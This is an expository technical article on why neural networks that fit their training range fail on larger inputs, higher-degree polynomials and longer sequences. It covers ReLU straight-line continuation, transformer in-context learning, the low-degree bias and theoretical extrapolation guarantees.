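# Extrapolation in neural networks: why models that fit their training range fail on larger values, higher degrees and longer inputs

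## What it means to go beyond the training range

A neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers, called weights. Training adjusts the weights until the network's predictions come close to the known correct outputs for a set of examples. These examples cover only some of the inputs, output values, function types and lengths that might come up later, and the part they cover is called the training range. Predicting for cases between the training examples is interpolation, and predicting for cases outside the training range is extrapolation. Networks that interpolate almost perfectly often extrapolate badly, even on tasks as simple as drawing a parabola or adding two numbers.

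The parabola is the easiest case to picture. Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *How Neural Networks Extrapolate*, trained small networks on 20,000 examples of quadratic functions, of which y = x² is the simplest, with inputs between −1 and 1 at the widest. They then tested inputs as large as 10. Inside the training range the predictions agree with the true curve, but outside it they follow nearly straight lines. A line that continues from x = 1 with the parabola's slope at that point reaches only 19 at x = 10, where the true value is 100. The gap widens further out. Rocha, Dutra and colleagues (2026), in *Exactness at Inference*, fitted x² between −3 and 3 and got about 1,100 from their network at x = 200, where the true value is 40,000. Errors also appear just outside the training range. The network in *Extrapolating from neural network models* (2020) learned x² from 100 points between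 0 and 1 and was already off the curve between 1 and 2.

### Feedforward networks and the universal approximation theorem

All of these are feedforward networks (also called multilayer perceptrons), the simplest type. The input passes through a stack of layers. Each unit in a layer takes a weighted sum of the numbers from the layer before, adds a constant, and applies a fixed curve to the result, the activation function. Without that curve the whole stack would collapse into one straight-line function, so every bend in the output comes from it. A very common choice is ReLU (rectified linear unit), max(0, x), which leaves positive numbers alone and turns negative ones into zero. With one input and one hidden layer of ReLU units the network is

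f(x) = c + Σᵢ aᵢ · max(0, wᵢx + bᵢ),

which is a chain of straight segments with at most one corner per unit. Other activation functions give smoother output. The sigmoid is S-shaped and levels off at both ends, and GELU, common in language models, is a rounded relative of ReLU.

The failure of such networks on x² is consistent with the universal approximation theorems, which guarantee a good approximation only on a bounded region of inputs. The common summary, "a neural network can approximate anything", leaves out this condition. For any continuous function g, closed and bounded region K of inputs, and tolerance ε, some network with one hidden layer stays within ε of g at every point of K, provided its activation function is not a polynomial. The number of units it needs depends on g, K and ε. The theorem doesn't show that training will find suitable weights, and it places no constraint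 on the network's output outside K.

A network usually cannot be guaranteed to fit a function well at every input, rather than only on a bounded region K. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) describes that requirement as too strong unless one also restricts how the function grows or decays. *Noncompact uniform universal approximation* (Van Nuland, 2023) shows that networks can approximate any continuous function that fades to zero far from the origin, to any tolerance, over the whole input space. They cannot do the same for sin x or eˣ unless the activation function is tailored to the task, and the usual theorems allow errors that grow exponentially, or faster, with the size of the input. A ReLU network cannot fit x² everywhere because it has finitely many straight segments, and the parabola eventually curves away from the last one. A bigger network can improve the fit inside K or cover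 a larger K, but there will always be inputs outside it.

### Transformers, least squares and two measures of error

Much of the evidence on arithmetic and polynomials comes from a different architecture, the transformer, which today's language models also use. A transformer reads a sequence of tokens (words, pieces of words, digits or single numbers) and keeps a vector, or list of numbers, for each. It updates the vector at one position using an operation called attention, which computes a match score zⱼ against every position j available to it, turns the scores into weights that add up to 1, aⱼ = exp(zⱼ) / Σᵣ exp(zᵣ), and takes the weighted average of the vectors at those positions. A small feedforward network then processes the result.

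Two further parts affect how large the numbers inside can get. A residual connection adds the output of a step to its input instead of replacing it, so a large value can travel through the whole stack. Layer normalisation does nearly the opposite: it subtracts from a vector z the mean m of its entries, divides by their spread, and applies a learned scale γ and shift β,

LN(z) = γ · (z − m) / √(s² + ε) + β,

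where s² is the variance of the entries and ε is here a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. However large z is, the result stays within a fixed distance of the origin.

A trained transformer can learn a new function from example pairs in its prompt, with no change to its weights. This is called in-context learning, and it allows an unusually clean test of extrapolation. In *Why Transformers Struggle with Distribution-Independent In-Context Learning*, Naim, Bolte and Asher (2025) give the model a list x₁, g(x₁), x₂, g(x₂) and so on, where g is a polynomial, and ask for g at a new x. In training, they draw inputs and coefficients uniformly from between −1 and 1. At test time, they draw the coefficients from between −σ and σ, so σ = 1 means no change. They compare the model with least squares, which chooses the coefficients that minimize the total squared error on the examples. A polynomial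 of degree n has n + 1 coefficients, so least squares recovers it exactly from n + 1 noise-free examples at different inputs, whatever the value of σ. With those examples in the prompt, the transformer's errors can't be due to missing information.

Two error measures recur. The mean squared error (MSE) is the average of (prediction − target)². The normalised version (NMSE) divides that by the average of target², so a model that always answers zero scores 1. For straight lines a + bx drawn as above, the average squared target is 4σ²/9, which is 0.44 at σ = 1 and 44 at σ = 10. The MSE of a model whose relative accuracy never changed would therefore rise a hundredfold. In the experiment by Naim and colleagues, the MSE for straight lines went from 0.000009 at σ = 1 to 27 at σ = 10, and the NMSE from 0.00002 to 0.65. The NMSE is more informative because it shows that at σ = 10 the model still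 beat a constant answer of zero, but not by much. Xu and colleagues reported percentage errors for the same reason, since their test ranges differed in size.

### Ways for a test to be harder than training

Researchers define "outside the training range" in several ways. *Location Attention for Extrapolation to Longer Sequences* (2019) counts a test case as extrapolation if at least one of its input features is outside the range of values that feature took in training. These ranges form a box, which can include areas far from any training example. If all the training points sit near the diagonal from (0, 0) to (1, 1), for example, the corner (0, 1) is inside the box but far from every point. A stricter definition replaces the box with the convex hull, the shape a rubber band would make around the points. Xu and colleagues count every input outside the region from which training examples can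 come as extrapolation, and define extrapolation error as the average loss over test cases outside that region.

These definitions cover only inputs, but outputs can also leave their training range, and either can happen without the other. *Known Unknowns* (2025), a study of materials and molecules, distinguishes between an unfamiliar class of material and a property value beyond any on record. In *TabularMath* (2026), a benchmark that turns school word problems into tables, 96.2% of the harder test cases have an answer above every answer in training, while on average 82.3% have all their main inputs within the training range.

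An addition experiment in *Logical Tasks for Measuring Extrapolation and Rule Comprehension* (2022) suggests that the range of outputs, rather than inputs, can be what limits extrapolation. The training sums a + b used numbers from 500 to 1,500. When at least one number was outside that range, a transformer still got some sums right, but only where the total fell between 1,000 and 3,000, the smallest and largest totals in training. So 1,600 + 400 is in the region where it could succeed, but 1,600 + 1,600, which totals 3,200, is not. The proposed explanation, that producing totals outside the training range never helped to reduce the training error, seems plausible, though the experiment doesn't test it directly.

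A model can also be tested on more complex functions of a familiar type. In degree extrapolation, for example, a model is trained on polynomials up to some degree and tested on polynomials of higher degree. *OMEGA* (2025) takes a similar approach with mathematics problems. It gives each problem a complexity score within its family, trains models on problems at or below a threshold, and tests them on problems above it.

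Inputs can also be longer than any in training, and staying correct on them is called length generalisation. *The Imitation Game* (2025) gives the example of a model that trains on additions of 10 to 30 digits and stays correct at 30 to 50. Failure on longer sums is one of the oldest complaints about transformers, and *Investigating the Limitations of Transformers with Simple Arithmetic Tasks* (2021) tested for it by going from 50 digits in training to 60 in testing.

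Finally, a test may require more computing steps than training did. In *What Makes Recurrence Generalize Across Lengths?* (2026), five entities each hold a ball of a different colour, pairs of them swap balls, and the model must say who ends up with which colour. Training uses 2 to 10 swaps and testing goes up to 80. Each swap adds text as well as a step, so the test increases both. *Is Chain-of-Thought Reasoning of LLMs a Mirage?* (2025) divides length generalisation into text length and number of reasoning steps. *How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?* (2025) uses the number puzzle Countdown to test larger puzzles separately from new combinations of known operations at a familiar puzzle size.

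The results suggest that these kinds of extrapolation are worth distinguishing, because a model can succeed at one and fail at a closely related one. The models in *Analysing Mathematical Reasoning Abilities of Neural Models* (2019) coped with adding larger numbers than they had trained on, but failed completely at adding more numbers at once. The suspected reason is that they added everything in parallel and kept no running subtotals.

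Experiments often change several things at once, sometimes openly. *Language Model Harnesses can be Compositional Generalizers* (2026), which studies software that lets a language model hand parts of a job to copies of itself, trains on texts of 32,000 to 64,000 tokens with two hidden items to find. One test uses 2 to 4 million tokens and eight items, so a failure there could come from the length, the item count or both.

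Widening a model's inputs can also widen the outputs it has to predict. Naim and colleagues also trained a transformer on functions of ten inputs and tried two shifts. Multiplying the outputs by 10 raised the NMSE from 0.23 to 0.79, and widening the inputs by a factor of only 3 raised it to 0.77. The target functions were ReLU networks without bias terms, so tripling the input also tripled the output. Large inputs may do far more damage than large outputs, but this comparison can't establish that because the input test changed both.

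### How degree widens the output range

Polynomials have the same entanglement, and it can be calculated. Let p(x) = a₀ + a₁x + … + aₙxⁿ, with every coefficient between −σ and σ. If x is between −1 and 1, no power of x exceeds 1 in size, so each of the n + 1 terms contributes at most σ, and p(x) is at most σ(n + 1) in size. If x can go up to 2, the terms can reach σ, 2σ, 4σ and so on up to 2ⁿσ, so p(x) can reach σ(2ⁿ⁺¹ − 1).

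| Degree | Largest output, inputs in [−1, 1] | Largest output, inputs in [−2, 2] |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2σ | 3σ |
| 3 | 4σ | 15σ |
| 6 | 7σ | 127σ |

These are worst cases, with every coefficient at its extreme. For coefficients drawn uniformly from the interval, the typical (root-mean-square) output at x = 1 is about 1.2σ for degree 3 and 1.5σ for degree 6. At x = 2, it is about 5σ for degree 3 and 43σ for degree 6.

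The choice of input interval determines what a degree test measures. When a model trained on degree 3 is tested on degree 6, the outputs on [−1, 1] are barely larger than before, so a failure probably comes from the new shapes. On [−2, 2], typical outputs near the edge are eight times larger, so a failure could come from either shape or size. Raising σ is a cleaner test in one respect, because it multiplies every output by the same factor without changing the shape. But in the in-context setting the example outputs are part of the prompt, so a larger σ increases the values the transformer reads as well as those it has to produce.

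### Numbers as polynomials

The length of a number corresponds to the degree of a polynomial. The number 347 is 3·10² + 4·10 + 7, the polynomial 3x² + 4x + 7 evaluated at x = 10. In general, an n-digit number is a polynomial of degree n − 1 evaluated at 10, with coefficients from 0 to 9. Going from three-digit to six-digit numbers raises the degree from 2 to 5, with the same ten possible coefficients.

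Long multiplication works like polynomial multiplication with the added step of carrying. With x = 10, 12 × 34 becomes (x + 2)(3x + 4), which expands to 3x² + 10x + 8. The middle coefficient is not a single digit, so we carry the 10 tens as one hundred and get 408.

The difficulty of a longer number depends on how the network receives it. If the number is a single value, each extra digit makes it about ten times larger, and the output-range problem returns in a severe form. If it is a string of digit tokens, the network has seen every symbol before, and the answer gets longer instead of larger, so only the extra positions and steps are unfamiliar. In *A Model of Errors in Transformers*, Raju and Netrapalli (2026) study tasks of this second kind, where tokens come from a small set and each step needs only a few of them (for addition, one digit from each number and a carry). This lets them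 use length alone as the measure of difficulty. Across eight such tasks and three large language models from 2025, accuracy mostly followed the curve they predicted, staying near 100% on short inputs and then falling as the inputs grew.

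## Why a perfect fit does not settle what lies outside the data

A perfect fit shows that a network agrees with the true function at the training examples. It leaves open what happens elsewhere, because countless other functions agree at the same points. If f is the true function and the training inputs are x₁, …, xₙ, then

f(x) + c · (x − x₁)(x − x₂) ⋯ (x − xₙ)

fits every example exactly for any number c, since one of the brackets is zero at each training input. More examples from the same interval don't remove the ambiguity. Even with every point between −1 and 1 in the training set, f(x) + c · max(0, x − 1) would fit as well as f does, and the two part ways as soon as x passes 1. A held-out test set usually comes from the same interval, so it can't reveal the difference either.

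Familiar functions can be almost as hard to tell apart as these contrived ones. The degree-9 Taylor polynomial of the sine, x − x³/6 + x⁵/120 − x⁷/5040 + x⁹/362880, stays within 0.007 of sin x between −π and π. At 3π, sin x is 0 but the polynomial is about 800.

### How well the data can separate two candidates

Aguilar, Hoelscher and colleagues (2026), in *Does Your Neural Network Extrapolate?*, make this precise. They treat two functions P₁ and P₂ as observationally equivalent on a window of inputs, up to a tolerance ε, if the root-mean-square difference between them over the training inputs is at most ε. They then ask how reliably any procedure could pick the right one from data. Suppose one of the two functions produces n examples, with random noise of standard deviation τ on each output, and a procedure has to name the function. Its success rate, measured on whichever function it identifies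 less often, satisfies

success rate ≤ Φ(√n · ε / 2τ),

where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard bell-curve variable falls below z. The gap between the functions, ε, is the signal. The noise left after averaging n examples is about τ/√n, so √n · ε/τ measures how clearly the gap stands out. When that ratio is near zero, the ceiling is Φ(0) = ½ and no procedure beats a coin toss. At a ratio of 4 the ceiling is 98%. The bound covers training loss, held-out loss and cross-validation (which repeatedly sets aside part of the training data as a test), because all of them use only examples from the window.

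The proof bounds the average of the two success rates, which is enough because the worse rate can't exceed the average. For fixed inputs, the n noisy outputs form a point in n-dimensional space, scattered around one centre if P₁ produced them and around another if P₂ did. The best procedure chooses the nearer centre and succeeds with probability Φ(S/2τ), where S is the distance between the centres. S² is the sum of the squared gaps at the n inputs, which is at most nε² on average. Since Φ(√v/2τ) is a concave function of v, replacing S² with its average can't lower the average success rate.

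For the sine and its Taylor polynomial, ε is 0.0016. With 128 examples and noise of 0.1, the ceiling is 54%, and raising it to 98% takes 62,500 examples. But the bound is uninformative when noise is low. Without noise, a single example at a point where the two functions differ is enough to tell them apart. Aguilar and colleagues' sine experiment had no noise, so the proposition doesn't explain its result. They make the weaker claim that many models fit the window almost equally well, and that the quality of the fit is a poor guide to which one continues correctly.

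This differs from the older "no free lunch" theorems, which show that no learning method beats any other outside its training data when performance is averaged over every conceivable target. Those theorems no longer apply if targets are assumed to be smooth, but that assumption doesn't help here because the sine and the polynomial are both smooth.

### The sine and its polynomial

Aguilar and colleagues trained a feedforward network with five hidden layers on 128 points of sin x between −π and π, and tested it between π and 3π. They also trained an otherwise identical network that took sin x and cos x as inputs instead of x, and tried TabPFN, a transformer pretrained to make predictions from tables of examples, and SINDy, which here builds a formula from a few powers of its inputs. The error is the mean absolute error as a percentage of the target's mean absolute value, so always predicting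 zero gives an error of 100%.

| Model | Inputs | Error inside [−π, π] | Error on [π, 3π] |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feedforward network | x | 0.3% | 155.9% |
| Feedforward network | sin x, cos x | 0.3% | 0.3% |
| TabPFN | x | 0.2% | 226.2% |
| TabPFN | sin x, cos x | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| SINDy | x | 0.0% | over 9,999% |

The two feedforward networks fit the training range equally well, but their errors outside it differ by a factor of about 520. The network that receives (sin x, cos x) does better because each pair is a point on a circle, and every test input lands on a part of the circle that the training inputs already cover. Extrapolation in x therefore becomes interpolation on the circle. This demonstrates the cause of the failure rather than a remedy, since one of the two new inputs is the answer itself, and knowing that the target is periodic, and with what period, already solves most of the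 problem.

When SINDy is fitted to data from the Taylor polynomial, its formula is exactly right outside the window too. When it is fitted to nearly identical data from the sine, its formula is far off there. TimesFM, a pretrained forecasting model, instead continued values of the polynomial as a sine wave, 9.5% away from the true sine and 99.8% away from the polynomial. In each case the continuation came from what was built into the method, and the data hardly affected it.

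### A square and an exponential

The second pair is x² and 4^(x−1). Both are 1 at x = 1 and 4 at x = 2, but at x = 10 they are 100 and 262,144. Aguilar and colleagues trained on 150 noisy examples with x between 1 and 2 and tested with x between 2 and 10. Log y is a straight line when plotted against log x for the square, and against x for the exponential. Aguilar and colleagues fitted both kinds of line to data from each function.

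| Data from | Straight line for log y against | Error inside [1, 2] | Outside, compared with x² | Outside, compared with 4^(x−1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| x² | log x | 1.0% | 3.2% | 99.8% |
| x² | x | 3.2% | over 9,999% | 13.5% |
| 4^(x−1) | log x | 3.1% | 5.6% | 99.8% |
| 4^(x−1) | x | 1.1% | over 9,999% | 12.8% |

The outcome depended almost entirely on the choice of coordinates. A line fitted against log x came out close to x² even when the data came from the exponential. In this case the error inside the window was lower for the right choice, 1.0% against 3.2%. This fits the theory, because these two functions differ enough for 150 examples to distinguish them.

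Switching to log coordinates was not enough. A feedforward network that received log x and predicted log y was still 83.3% off on the square, and TabPFN was 85.4% off, slightly worse than its 80.3% on the raw numbers. Taking logs brings the test inputs closer to the training inputs, but they still run from 0.69 to 2.30, while training covered 0 to 0.69. TabPFN's predictions also stay within the range of its training outputs. Always answering 4, the largest noise-free training output, would give an error of about 90%.

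### Choosing between candidates in practice

Cross-validation does better than chance at choosing a model that extrapolates well, but it isn't reliable. Aguilar and colleagues ran 300 trials with noisy examples of the sine between −π and 0. Each trial had four candidates: least squares on sine and cosine inputs, polynomials of degree 7 and 9, and a straight line. Cross-validation chose the sine and cosine inputs 244 times and one of the polynomials 56 times. Testing the candidates on fresh examples between 0 and π, just past the training range, gave the right choice every time.

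Such a strip helps because two functions that separate at a rate r beyond the boundary have a root-mean-square gap of at least rδ/√3 over a strip of width δ. This bound grows with δ, however small the gap was inside the training range. But the strip must be wide enough. With one 0.04 wide, slightly over 1% of the training window, the choice was right only 72% of the time. The strip also requires data from outside the training range, which may not be available.

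Sometimes a model that fits better inside the training range does worse outside it. On a two-input periodic task, a network received sine and cosine inputs with a frequency 10% too low. Its error inside the training range was 0.004, lower than the 0.008 with the exact frequency, but outside the range it was about 30 times higher.

The pattern also holds on scientific data, with some qualifications. A least-squares line fitted to the logarithms of data from planets close to their stars recovered Kepler's third law almost exactly and predicted the periods of more distant planets to within 3.8%. A network trained on the raw numbers was off by 79.0%. A classifier trained to find protein-coding DNA in yeast transferred much better to five other organisms when researchers added features based on the genetic code. On tumour images from an unseen hospital, correcting the stain colours with a physical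 model raised the score from 0.75 to 0.98 (0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect). A generic standardisation of each image, which uses no knowledge of stains, did equally well, so this case is weaker evidence that knowing the true mechanism helps.

Even a network that can represent the right pattern may not learn it. Aguilar and colleagues built sequences whose labels repeat with a fixed period, and trained a transformer and two other sequence models on them. When the position signals were set to the exact period, errors beyond the training length were at most 0.2%. When the models had to learn the frequency, they seldom succeeded, and average errors ranged from about 5% to over 99%.

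### The preference for low degree

If several functions fit the data equally well, the architecture, starting weights and training procedure must determine which one the network learns. When all inputs are −1 or +1, one can sometimes predict this choice exactly. Take the product x₁x₂ and suppose that at least one of the two inputs is +1 in every training example. Then (x₁ − 1)(x₂ − 1) = 0 throughout training, so x₁x₂ = x₁ + x₂ − 1.

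| x₁ | x₂ | In training | x₁x₂ | x₁ + x₂ − 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| +1 | +1 | yes | 1 | 1 |
| +1 | −1 | yes | −1 | −1 |
| −1 | +1 | yes | −1 | −1 |
| −1 | −1 | no | 1 | −3 |

The sum has degree 1 and the product has degree 2, so a model that learns the lowest-degree fit will output −3 at the missing point. Other functions fit as well. Adding c(x₁ − 1)(x₂ − 1) to the product leaves its values on the training data unchanged but gives 1 + 4c at the missing point, which can be any number depending on c.

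Abbe, Bengio and colleagues (2023), in *Generalization on the Unseen, Logic Reasoning and Degree Curriculum*, studied this setting, where a model sees every input in one part of the input space and none in the rest. Any function of ±1 inputs is a weighted sum of products of distinct inputs, since the square of each input is 1. Abbe and colleagues add up the squared coefficients at each degree and compare functions by these totals, starting from the highest degree. The minimum-degree interpolator is the function that fits the training data with the least weight on high degrees, and it is always unique.

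The majority vote of three voters, each voting +1 or −1, is ½(x₁ + x₂ + x₃ − x₁x₂x₃). Suppose voters 1 and 2 never both vote −1 in the training data. The minimum-degree interpolator, the lowest-degree polynomial that fits those data exactly, is then ½(x₁ + x₂ + 2x₃ − x₁x₃ − x₂x₃). When voters 1 and 2 do both vote −1, it reduces to 2x₃ − 1, so if voter 3 votes +1, it outputs +1 even though the majority voted −1.

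The strength of the evidence for this low-degree preference depends on the model. Abbe and colleagues proved it for random-feature models, which have one hidden layer of fixed random weights and train only the output weights, and for two kinds of network without activation functions. The random-feature proof assumes that the target depends on only a few of many inputs. For transformers the evidence is experimental and comes from encoder-only models, in which every position can attend to every other. The preference may fade when each position can attend only to earlier ones, as in most language models, or when the target depends on many inputs. Lintilhac (2026), in *A Sharper Picture of Generalization in Transformers*, also notes that the evidence for transformers is thin, and proves a guarantee for them on low-degree targets, but only for an idealised training procedure. *Making Transformers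 Logical* (2026) nevertheless treats the preference as a substantial obstacle to extrapolation in logic problems.

The rule also gives one explanation of why longer inputs cause trouble. Suppose some input positions never varied in training. *Low-Dimension-to-High-Dimension Generalization And Its Implications for Length Generalization* (2024) proves that the minimum-degree interpolator ignores those positions. If it used one, we could fix that position at its training value, 1. The result would still fit the training data and would put less weight on high degrees, which would contradict the interpolator's definition. So if the true answer depends on those positions, a model that follows the rule must get some longer inputs wrong.

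### Where the low-degree rule breaks

Pushkin, Berthier and Abbe (2024), in *On the Minimal Degree Bias in Generalization on the Unseen*, asked whether the rule still holds when inputs can be any real number. It does for random-feature models if the random weights are tiny, the hidden layer is large, and the activation function is a polynomial with no missing powers. This is roughly because each hidden unit then applies its activation to a very small number, whose square is smaller still. A quadratic term therefore needs very large output weights, and gradient descent that starts from zero finds the fit with the smallest output weights.

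With the usual scaling of the random weights, the rule often fails. In one of the paper's examples, the output is always 1 and x₁ is always 1 in training. The lowest-degree fit is the constant 1, but a model with activation (1 + x)² learns 0.6 + 0.4x₁. With (1 + x)⁴ the model learns a quadratic, and with a sigmoid it stays close to the constant 1.

Transformers gave mixed results too. Pushkin and colleagues repeated the product experiment with inputs −1, 0 and 1, again with at least one of x₁ and x₂ equal to 1 in training. The transformer's coefficients settled near those of a degree-4 polynomial,

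½(x₁ + x₂ − x₁² + x₁x₂ − x₂² + x₁²x₂²).

On these nine input pairs, that polynomial equals the smaller of the two inputs. At (−1, −1) it gives −1, where the product is 1 and the lowest-degree fit gives −3. Taking the smaller input is a simple rule, though not when simplicity is measured by polynomial degree. In another test, with a constant target, the transformer did learn the lowest-degree answer.

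How the inputs are encoded also matters. The low-degree rule holds again for random-feature models with the usual scaling if the symbols are equally spaced points on the unit circle in the complex plane. With two symbols, these points are −1 and +1. Pushkin and colleagues conclude that the ±1 setting is a special case. A low-degree preference is therefore a plausible guess about a new model, but it needs checking.

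### Assumptions that make extrapolation possible

Any guarantee about values outside the data has to restrict the target in some way. *Extrapolation in Statistical Learning with Extreme Value Theory* (2026), a review, describes a restriction due to Pfister and Bühlmann, which assumes that the target's derivatives of some order q are no more extreme outside the data than inside. For x² on [−1, 1] and q = 1, the slope stays between −2 and 2, so at x = 10 the function has to lie between −17 and 19. The true value is 100, so the assumption is false for this target when q = 1. With q = 2, the second derivative has to be 2 everywhere, and x² is the only possibility. The sine meets the condition for q = 1 and its Taylor polynomial doesn't, so the assumption would rule out the polynomial, but the data inside the window can't show that the assumption holds.

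One can also supply knowledge about the region outside the data. *Anchor-Based Function Extrapolation with Proven Bounds and Projection Guarantees* (2026) uses known "anchor" functions to define a set that must contain the target function in that region. Moving any model's prediction to the nearest point of that set can't increase its error.

Even under the right assumption, a small error inside the training range can grow outside it. *Extrapolation across Phase Transitions with Polynomial and Kernel Regression* (Wei, Zampetakis and Sous, 2026) measures this growth with a transfer coefficient, the mean squared error in the test region divided by the mean squared error in the training region. The worst-case coefficient is infinite if the model's error can be any function, but finite if the error is a combination of a fixed list of features, such as powers of x. In the finite case, it is the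 largest generalised eigenvalue of two matrices, which hold the average products of the features in each region, so it can be computed from the inputs alone.

In one dimension we can work it out by hand. For an error that is a polynomial of degree n, with training inputs spread evenly over [−1, 1] and a test at a single point x, the worst case is the sum of (2k + 1)Pₖ(x)² for k from 0 to n, where Pₖ is the k-th Legendre polynomial. At x = 2 this gives:

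| Degree of the error | Worst-case growth of the squared error at x = 2 |
|---|---|
| 1 | 13 |
| 2 | 164 |
| 3 | 2,187 |
| 6 | about 5.7 million |

A degree-6 fit with a mean squared error of one millionth inside the training range can be off by more than 2 at x = 2. A little noise in the examples is enough to make even a least-squares fit inaccurate further outside that range.

Wei and colleagues tested the idea on five physical systems that change state at a critical point, training models on one side of that point and predicting the other. In one system, a magnet, the energy has a single lowest point above the critical temperature and two below it. Polynomials and kernel methods, which both use predefined features, predicted the structure on the unseen side in all five systems. Neural networks did not, although a plain feedforward network had the smallest error on the measured quantity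 itself in one system, a heated fluid. The error of the polynomial and kernel fits grew as a power of the distance from the training region. The polynomials had an advantage on the magnet because its energy is exactly a low-degree polynomial in its magnetisation. This was only approximately true of the other four systems.

### How far a guarantee can reach

The most general recent guarantee is for holomorphic functions, which extend smoothly to complex inputs. In *Into the Danger Zone*, Adcock, Brugiapaglia and Wang (2026) study how far beyond data on [−1, 1] one can predict such a function with an error that shrinks to zero as the data grow. For one input, the limit comes from the largest ellipse in the complex plane, with foci at −1 and 1, inside which the function remains holomorphic. Polynomial fits can reach any real point inside it. For example, 1/(1 + x²) is smooth for all real x but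 blows up at x = i. The ellipse through i crosses the positive real line at √2, so data on [−1, 1] allow predictions up to just under 1.41. Polynomials, sines and exponentials have no such limit.

Extrapolating a degree-n fit to a point R > 1 can multiply its errors by about n · g(R)ⁿ, where g(R) = R + √(R² − 1). At R = 2, each extra degree multiplies the squared error by roughly g(2)² ≈ 14, as in the table above. Controlling this growth requires limiting the degree, but the error then shrinks much more slowly as the fit gets larger.

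The main theorem of Adcock and colleagues is about functions of many inputs, most of which matter little. Each input i has a number bᵢ, which is large if the function is rough in that input, and a budget E limits how far the function extends into the complex plane in all inputs together. Suppose the bᵢ fall off fast enough, at a speed described by a number p between 0 and 1. Then, from m examples on [−1, 1] in every input, the error on the larger box [−R, R] shrinks like m^(1−1/p), up to logarithmic factors, as long as

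R < ½(r + 1/r), with r = (1 + E/Σbᵢ)^(p/(2−p)).

This is the same rate as inside the training range, and it holds for any test distribution in the larger box, but the box can be only slightly larger than the training range. With p = ½, where the error shrinks like 1/m, R can be at most 1.03 if E equals the sum of the bᵢ, and at most 1.34 if E is ten times that sum. For inputs that matter less and less, the permitted range can grow without limit, but the error then shrinks more slowly.

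Noise in the training outputs also limits the accuracy. If each output can be off by up to one in a million, the guaranteed accuracy for p = ½ is on the order of one in ten thousand.

The theorem also concerns networks that hardly anyone would train. Adcock and colleagues construct them to imitate polynomials, with hidden weights restricted to a fixed set of values, and the polynomial method behind them would have to solve a huge number of least-squares problems and keep the best solution. They also trained an ordinary feedforward network, which the theorem doesn't cover, on a formula for the weight of an aircraft wing. The result was encouraging, as the error outside the training box kept falling as the data grew, though more slowly than inside.

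The parabola is holomorphic everywhere and has a constant second derivative, which makes it one of the easiest functions to extrapolate. The ordinary networks of Xu and colleagues still failed to extrapolate it, so in this case the failure came from the network rather than the target function.

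## What feedforward networks predict outside the training range

The activation function largely determines how a feedforward network's output behaves far from the training data. ReLU networks continue in a straight line, sigmoid and tanh networks level off, and networks that multiply their hidden values can follow a curve. These predictions are accurate only when the target function has the same form, so a network may extrapolate well because its builder already knew what form to expect.

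### Straight lines from ReLU networks

Suppose the input is tv, where v is a fixed direction and t grows. In a ReLU network with one hidden layer, unit i has weights wᵢ and bias bᵢ, so it receives t(wᵢ · v) + bᵢ. This quantity changes sign at most once, at t = −bᵢ/(wᵢ · v), so the unit switches on or off at most once. Beyond the last switch, every active unit contributes a straight line and every inactive one contributes zero, so the output is a straight line. Its slope is the sum of aᵢ(wᵢ · v) over the active units, where aᵢ is the output weight of unit i. A deeper network can have more corners along the ray, but still only finitely many, so its output also eventually becomes a straight line.

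By this argument, the last corner could still lie far beyond the data, with many bends before it, so Xu and colleagues proved how quickly the output straightens. Their theorem covers an idealised network with one hidden layer of unlimited width, random starting weights and infinitesimally small training steps. Training such a network gives the same result as kernel regression, which predicts the output for a new input from its similarity to each training input. The neural tangent kernel (NTK) measures this similarity by how much a small change in the weights that alters the output at one input also alters it at the other.

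In this regime, f((t + h)v) − f(tv) approaches β · h as t grows, for any direction v and any step h > 0. The slope β depends on the direction and the training data. The difference between β and the slope over the step shrinks like 1/t.

The share of units that switch beyond distance t illustrates this rate. If the weights and constants start as independent draws from the same normal distribution and v has length 1, this share is arctan(1/t)/π, which is 25% at t = 1, 10% at t = 3 and 3% at t = 10. Training barely changes the individual weights in this regime, so the shares stay about the same.

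The predictions of ordinary-sized networks also straighten quickly outside the training range. Xu and colleagues tested more than 2,000 combinations of task, training range and network settings, following each network's predictions outward from the edge of the training region in 5,000 random directions. They fitted a straight line to the predictions in each direction and computed R², the share of the variation that the line accounts for. More than 96% of the values were above 0.99. Curves can also have a high R² over such a long stretch, but the true parabola would score about 0.95, which is lower than most of the networks' scores.

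If the training inputs for the parabola y = x² lie between −1 and 1, the slope at the right-hand edge is 2. The line that continues from there with the same slope is y = 2x − 1, which is (x − 1)² below the parabola.

| x | x² | Tangent, 2x − 1 | Shortfall | Shortfall as a share of x² |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 2.25 | 2 | 0.25 | 11% |
| 3 | 9 | 5 | 4 | 44% |
| 10 | 100 | 19 | 81 | 81% |

A trained network follows this line only roughly. Its last straight piece inside the training range cuts across the curve, so its slope is usually a little below 2. Training also never adjusts a unit that is off for every training input. If such a unit switches on beyond x = 1, it adds a corner that depends only on its random starting weights.

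More data from the same range doesn't help networks much in predicting values outside it. Rocha and colleagues fitted x² between −3 and 3 with networks of twelve hidden units, using from 5 to 150 evenly spaced points. The error inside the range fell from 0.399 to 0.052, but the number of corners in use, where the slope of the fitted curve changes, rose only from 10 to 12. The extra points mostly improved the positions of existing corners, and the prediction beyond the outermost corner was still a straight line.

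### Targets that a straight line fits

A straight-line continuation is correct when the target is straight along every ray. For a linear target β · x in d dimensions, Xu and colleagues proved that as few as 2d training examples let the idealised network recover the function at any distance, provided they include d inputs at right angles to one another and their opposites. Each hidden unit is on for half of the input space, so one input from each opposite pair switches it on. Each unit is therefore trained on d independent examples, which is enough to fix a slope in d dimensions. When Xu and colleagues ran the exact kernel calculation on 100 such training sets, the test error was zero up to rounding.

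Training examples are rarely chosen this carefully, so they also proved a more practical version. If the training region contains a connected set that meets every ray from the origin, as a box around the origin does, the learned function converges to the linear target as the number of examples grows. Linear regression needs only d linearly independent inputs, where d is the input dimension, because these determine a linear function. A ReLU network needs more because it can also represent functions that bend. If all the training inputs are positive, for example, |x| fits the data as well as x does.

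Xu and colleagues trained feedforward networks with up to 32 inputs on linear targets, using training ranges of up to ±10 and test ranges of up to ±50. The networks extrapolated well when the training inputs covered all directions, but often failed when one input stayed at 0.1 throughout training or some inputs were always positive.

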